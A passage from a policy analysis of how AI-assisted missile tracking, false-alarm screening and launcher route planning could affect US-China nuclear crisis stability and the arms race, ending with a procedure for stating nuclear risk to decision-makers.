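AI that screens warning data could greatly reduce this problem. If it cut false alarms to one day in 100,000 without missing more attacks, an alarm would have a 91 per cent chance of being real, even at the lower prior. More importantly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would fall from 31 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

The result depends on which error the designers tune the software to avoid. Chinese technical writers have worried mainly about missing a real attack. Software tuned to avoid that might detect 99.9 per cent of attacks but give a false alarm on one day in 100. An alarm would then be real 1 per cent of the time at the lower prior and about half the time at the higher one. Officers might learn to ignore alarms in calm periods, then face one in a crisis that is about as likely to be real as false.

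Software could also lead an officer to count suspicion twice. Suppose the software takes political tension into account and reports a 91 per cent chance of attack. An officer who doesn't know this may assume the figure reflects sensor data alone and raise it because relations are bad. If the officer makes the same adjustment as the software, the estimate becomes 99.9 per cent, although no sensor has detected anything new. A warning display should therefore show the sensor evidence separately from any assumption about the enemy's intentions.

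### Effects on the arms race

Arms-race stability needs its own assessment because the same change can make a crisis less dangerous but an arms race worse. China's silos, for example, give an attacker more targets, which should reduce the pressure on Beijing to fire early. But Americans who want to be able to destroy the silos will ask for more warheads. Assigning two warheads to each of the 320 new silos and the roughly 50 planned for the DF-5 would take about 740, more than 40 per cent of what the United States now deploys.

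Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American capabilities could put strong pressure on China either to expand its forces or to adopt a different posture, such as launch on warning. China has since expanded its forces and appears to be preparing to change its posture. The forecast deserves credit, but the cause of the build-up is disputed, and American capabilities may not have been the reason for it.

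How long an arms race lasts depends on what each side is trying to achieve. Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, warned that competition would be much harder to contain if China wanted more than a secure second-strike capability and felt compelled to build forces for managing escalation. China would then need a suitable reply to each limited nuclear strike the United States might threaten, so every new American option could justify a new Chinese one.

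The direction of American policy could encourage this. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as favouring "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a war between great powers. AI that helped commanders choose targets for limited strikes could make those strikes seem more usable to Washington and more threatening to Beijing.

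Russia makes the race harder to stop. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, use "tripolarity" for a world with three leading nuclear powers. If Washington added 300 warheads because of China's silos, Moscow could not be sure the warheads would never be aimed at Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, so neither country would face a legal ceiling if it chose to respond. Kristensen and Korda point out that the public also lost the data from the treaty's declarations. Greater uncertainty about existing forces leaves more room for worst-case estimates.

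### Where AI could make war less likely

| Use of AI | Likely effect in a crisis | Likely effect on the arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking China's mobile missiles | Worse, because waiting looks more dangerous | Worse, as China adds launchers and decoys |
| Reducing false alarms | Better, unless officers trust the software too much | Small |
| Planning launcher routes and decoys | Better, because more weapons survive | Mixed, since the other side may buy more sensors |
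| Finding flaws in a country's own command network | Better | Small |
| Proposing faster responses | Worse if leaders use the time to act sooner, better if they use it to check | Small |

Protecting launchers can be as valuable as improving warning. Launcher crews tend to repeat convenient routes, and a tracking program can learn them. Planning software could instead choose at random among the routes that roads and bridges allow. If this lowered an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 80 per cent, an average of 20 out of 100 launchers would survive instead of 5. Chinese leaders would then have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. That would make Americans safer too, though it would also leave more missiles to hit American cities if war came.

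Finding flaws in one's own network is less troubling, because neither government gains much from confusion in the other's nuclear command. However, the same skill also helps attackers.

Perry World House thinks that measures covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear subjects. This view has some basis, since the United States and China have already affirmed human control over nuclear use, and the UN General Assembly has adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. But such measures don't restrict the sensors and software that help find an opponent's missiles.

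### Should Washington hold back?

Each government sees its own strategy as a response to the other's. Zhao's September 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, attributes much of the nuclear danger to this gap in perception, which could drive a competition that neither side fully intends.

Zhao writes that mainstream Chinese analysts use two criteria to judge whether a nuclear strategy is aggressive: whether the country wants nuclear weapons to deal with non-nuclear threats as well as nuclear ones, and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think American strategy is aggressive by both criteria. Successive American policy reviews have kept a role for nuclear weapons against some non-nuclear threats, and American officials speak of "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. American scholars have also debated nuclear primacy,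 the ability to disarm an opponent.

American officials see the same facts differently. They say they would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, and that their main aim towards China is to deter Chinese first use. They consider damage limitation a sensible goal that superior forces make possible, and they worry more about the unexplained growth of China's arsenal. An American official can therefore describe a program that tracks Chinese launchers as a way to save lives after China has attacked, while a Chinese analyst can describe the same program as preparation for attacking China first.

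Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement soon. He wants both governments to study how their own policies look to the other side before assuming the worst about its intentions, and he recommends practical steps on transparency, signalling and restraint. His even-handedness is useful to planners because it makes a forecast harder to bias, since someone who asks only why China misreads American moves will probably overlook American misreadings of China.

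#### The case for restraint

Supporters of restraint want Washington to accept that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation and to stop trying. Glaser and Fetter (2016) concluded that the United States should not preserve its ability to limit damage from China. They argued that the benefits would be small, because China could respond, and that the effort would strain relations and add to the pressure to escalate in a crisis. They quote Chinese experts who found it suspicious that Washington would not answer "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?"

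The United States could acknowledge its vulnerability without changing any hardware. But Beijing would have reason to doubt the acknowledgement if the Pentagon kept buying software to track missile launchers, and Beijing could not verify a promise to stop using that software.

Others hope to secure restraint through a treaty. Before the November summit, Zhang (2026) argued in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that the meeting could start work on an agreement among the three countries. The summit produced only a promise of talks, with no date set.

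#### The case for competing and accepting the risk

Lieber and Press conclude from technological change that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal, because deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". They argue that if war breaks out, destroying Chinese missiles before launch could save millions of lives.

Whether better tracking is worth the risk depends on how much it would raise the chance of nuclear war and how much harm a "small" nuclear attack would do. No study has measured either well. If tracking reduced the number of Chinese warheads that could reach the United States from 20 to five, and each did the same harm, expected damage would fall as long as the chance of nuclear war rose less than fourfold. But the first few explosions might do most of the harm to a country's government and economy. If 20 warheads would do 100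 units of harm and five would do 60, an increase of about two thirds in the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

The software also has to work for decades against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. If China restored the original 20 survivors by building decoys, the United States would have paid for the tracker and would still face the extra risk of war, with no benefit.

#### The worry about deterrence

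Some critics of restraint care more about preventing a conventional war than winning a nuclear one. They fear that if China were confident it could retaliate with nuclear weapons, it would act more boldly over Taiwan, and that Japan and other allies would doubt America's promise to defend them. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, noted that Washington had long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability, even though she thought China's improvements at the time were largely meant to help its forces survive. To these critics, an American programme that Beijing dislikes may be working as intended, and cancelling it would teach Beijing that it can stop such programmes by complaining.

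The worry is strongest when a system is needed for conventional defence. The DF-26 missile is the clearest case. About 200 of its 300 launchers probably have no nuclear mission, and they threaten American bases and ships. Giving up the ability to find them would weaken the defence of Taiwan. But if the software cannot distinguish conventional launchers from nuclear ones, destroying 90 at random would eliminate, on average, 30 with a nuclear role.

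The argument that AI missile tracking protects allies is much weaker when the system mainly threatens intercontinental missiles deep inside China. Those missiles cannot stop an American fleet, and destroying them would give allies little conventional protection. Reassuring allies by other means can also be dangerous. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) reports expert forecasts in which the forward deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific raised the risk of a nuclear exchange more than any other factor. The forecasters still considered an exchange unlikely. If their ranking is right, giving up an AI tracker and sending nuclear weapons to Asia to compensate allies might increase the total risk.

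Restraint and competition are compatible. Williams (2026), in *Trilateral "Denuclearization"*, recommends using talks with Beijing and Moscow to promote transparency and prepare for arms control, while trying to outdo both in nuclear diplomacy. Washington could similarly keep improving its tracking of China's conventional missiles near Taiwan and protect its own networks, but not connect its tracking of China's inland intercontinental launchers to weapons that could strike them.

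That last kind of system has the worst trade-off unless it is nearly perfect. With 20 survivors in 100, no sensible president could use it for a first strike, yet it might still lead Beijing to keep missiles armed and ready to launch on warning. Its supporters would need to show that it could keep the number of survivors very low after China had adapted, and that the benefit would outweigh the added danger of a false alarm.

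### Stating the overall risk

After working through these questions, a planner has to give a decision-maker an answer. A single word such as "destabilising" leaves out too much, and a single number looks more certain than it is. The following procedure takes a page or less.

1. Define the comparison. State the American system, the period, and what would happen without the system. Most of the risk of a war over Taiwan would exist anyway.
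2. Assess crisis and arms-race effects separately, and don't add them together. More launchers in 2031 and a higher chance of war next year have no common unit.
3. Base China's reaction on what its leaders probably believe about the system's performance, even if tests show something different.
4. Break the path to nuclear use into steps and give each a central estimate and a range. Mark which figures come from data and which are judgement.
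5. Look for a shared cause that could make several steps fail together, such as the loss of a command network.
6. Name the evidence that would change the estimate, and by roughly how much.

In the earlier illustrative forecast, missile tracking combined with Golden Dome raised from 30 to 45 per cent the chance that China would visibly increase its nuclear readiness in a serious crisis. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a crisis in a given year, and a 2 per cent chance that raised readiness leads to nuclear use by either side, the yearly risk of nuclear use along this path is 0.03 per cent without the system (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.02) and 0.045 per cent with it.

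The range of plausible estimates is far wider than the difference between those figures. If the chance of a crisis could be anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent, and the chance of nuclear use after raised readiness from 0.5 to 8 per cent, the yearly risk with the system runs from about 0.005 to 0.36 per cent. Both extremes require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, so they are less likely than the middle. The ratio between the two cases is easier to defend than either risk estimate, because an error in the chance of a crisis changes both by the same proportion.

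The statement for the decision-maker might read: "Along the path we examined, the system would raise the yearly risk of nuclear use by about half, from roughly 3 in 10,000 to 4.5 in 10,000. The true level could be several times higher or lower. The increase could be much larger if Chinese leaders believe the system can find nearly all their mobile missiles, but it could disappear if they think decoys will defeat it. Separately, China will probably build more launchers and decoys over the next five years. We would raise the estimate sharply if China began keeping warheads on the missiles in its new silos."
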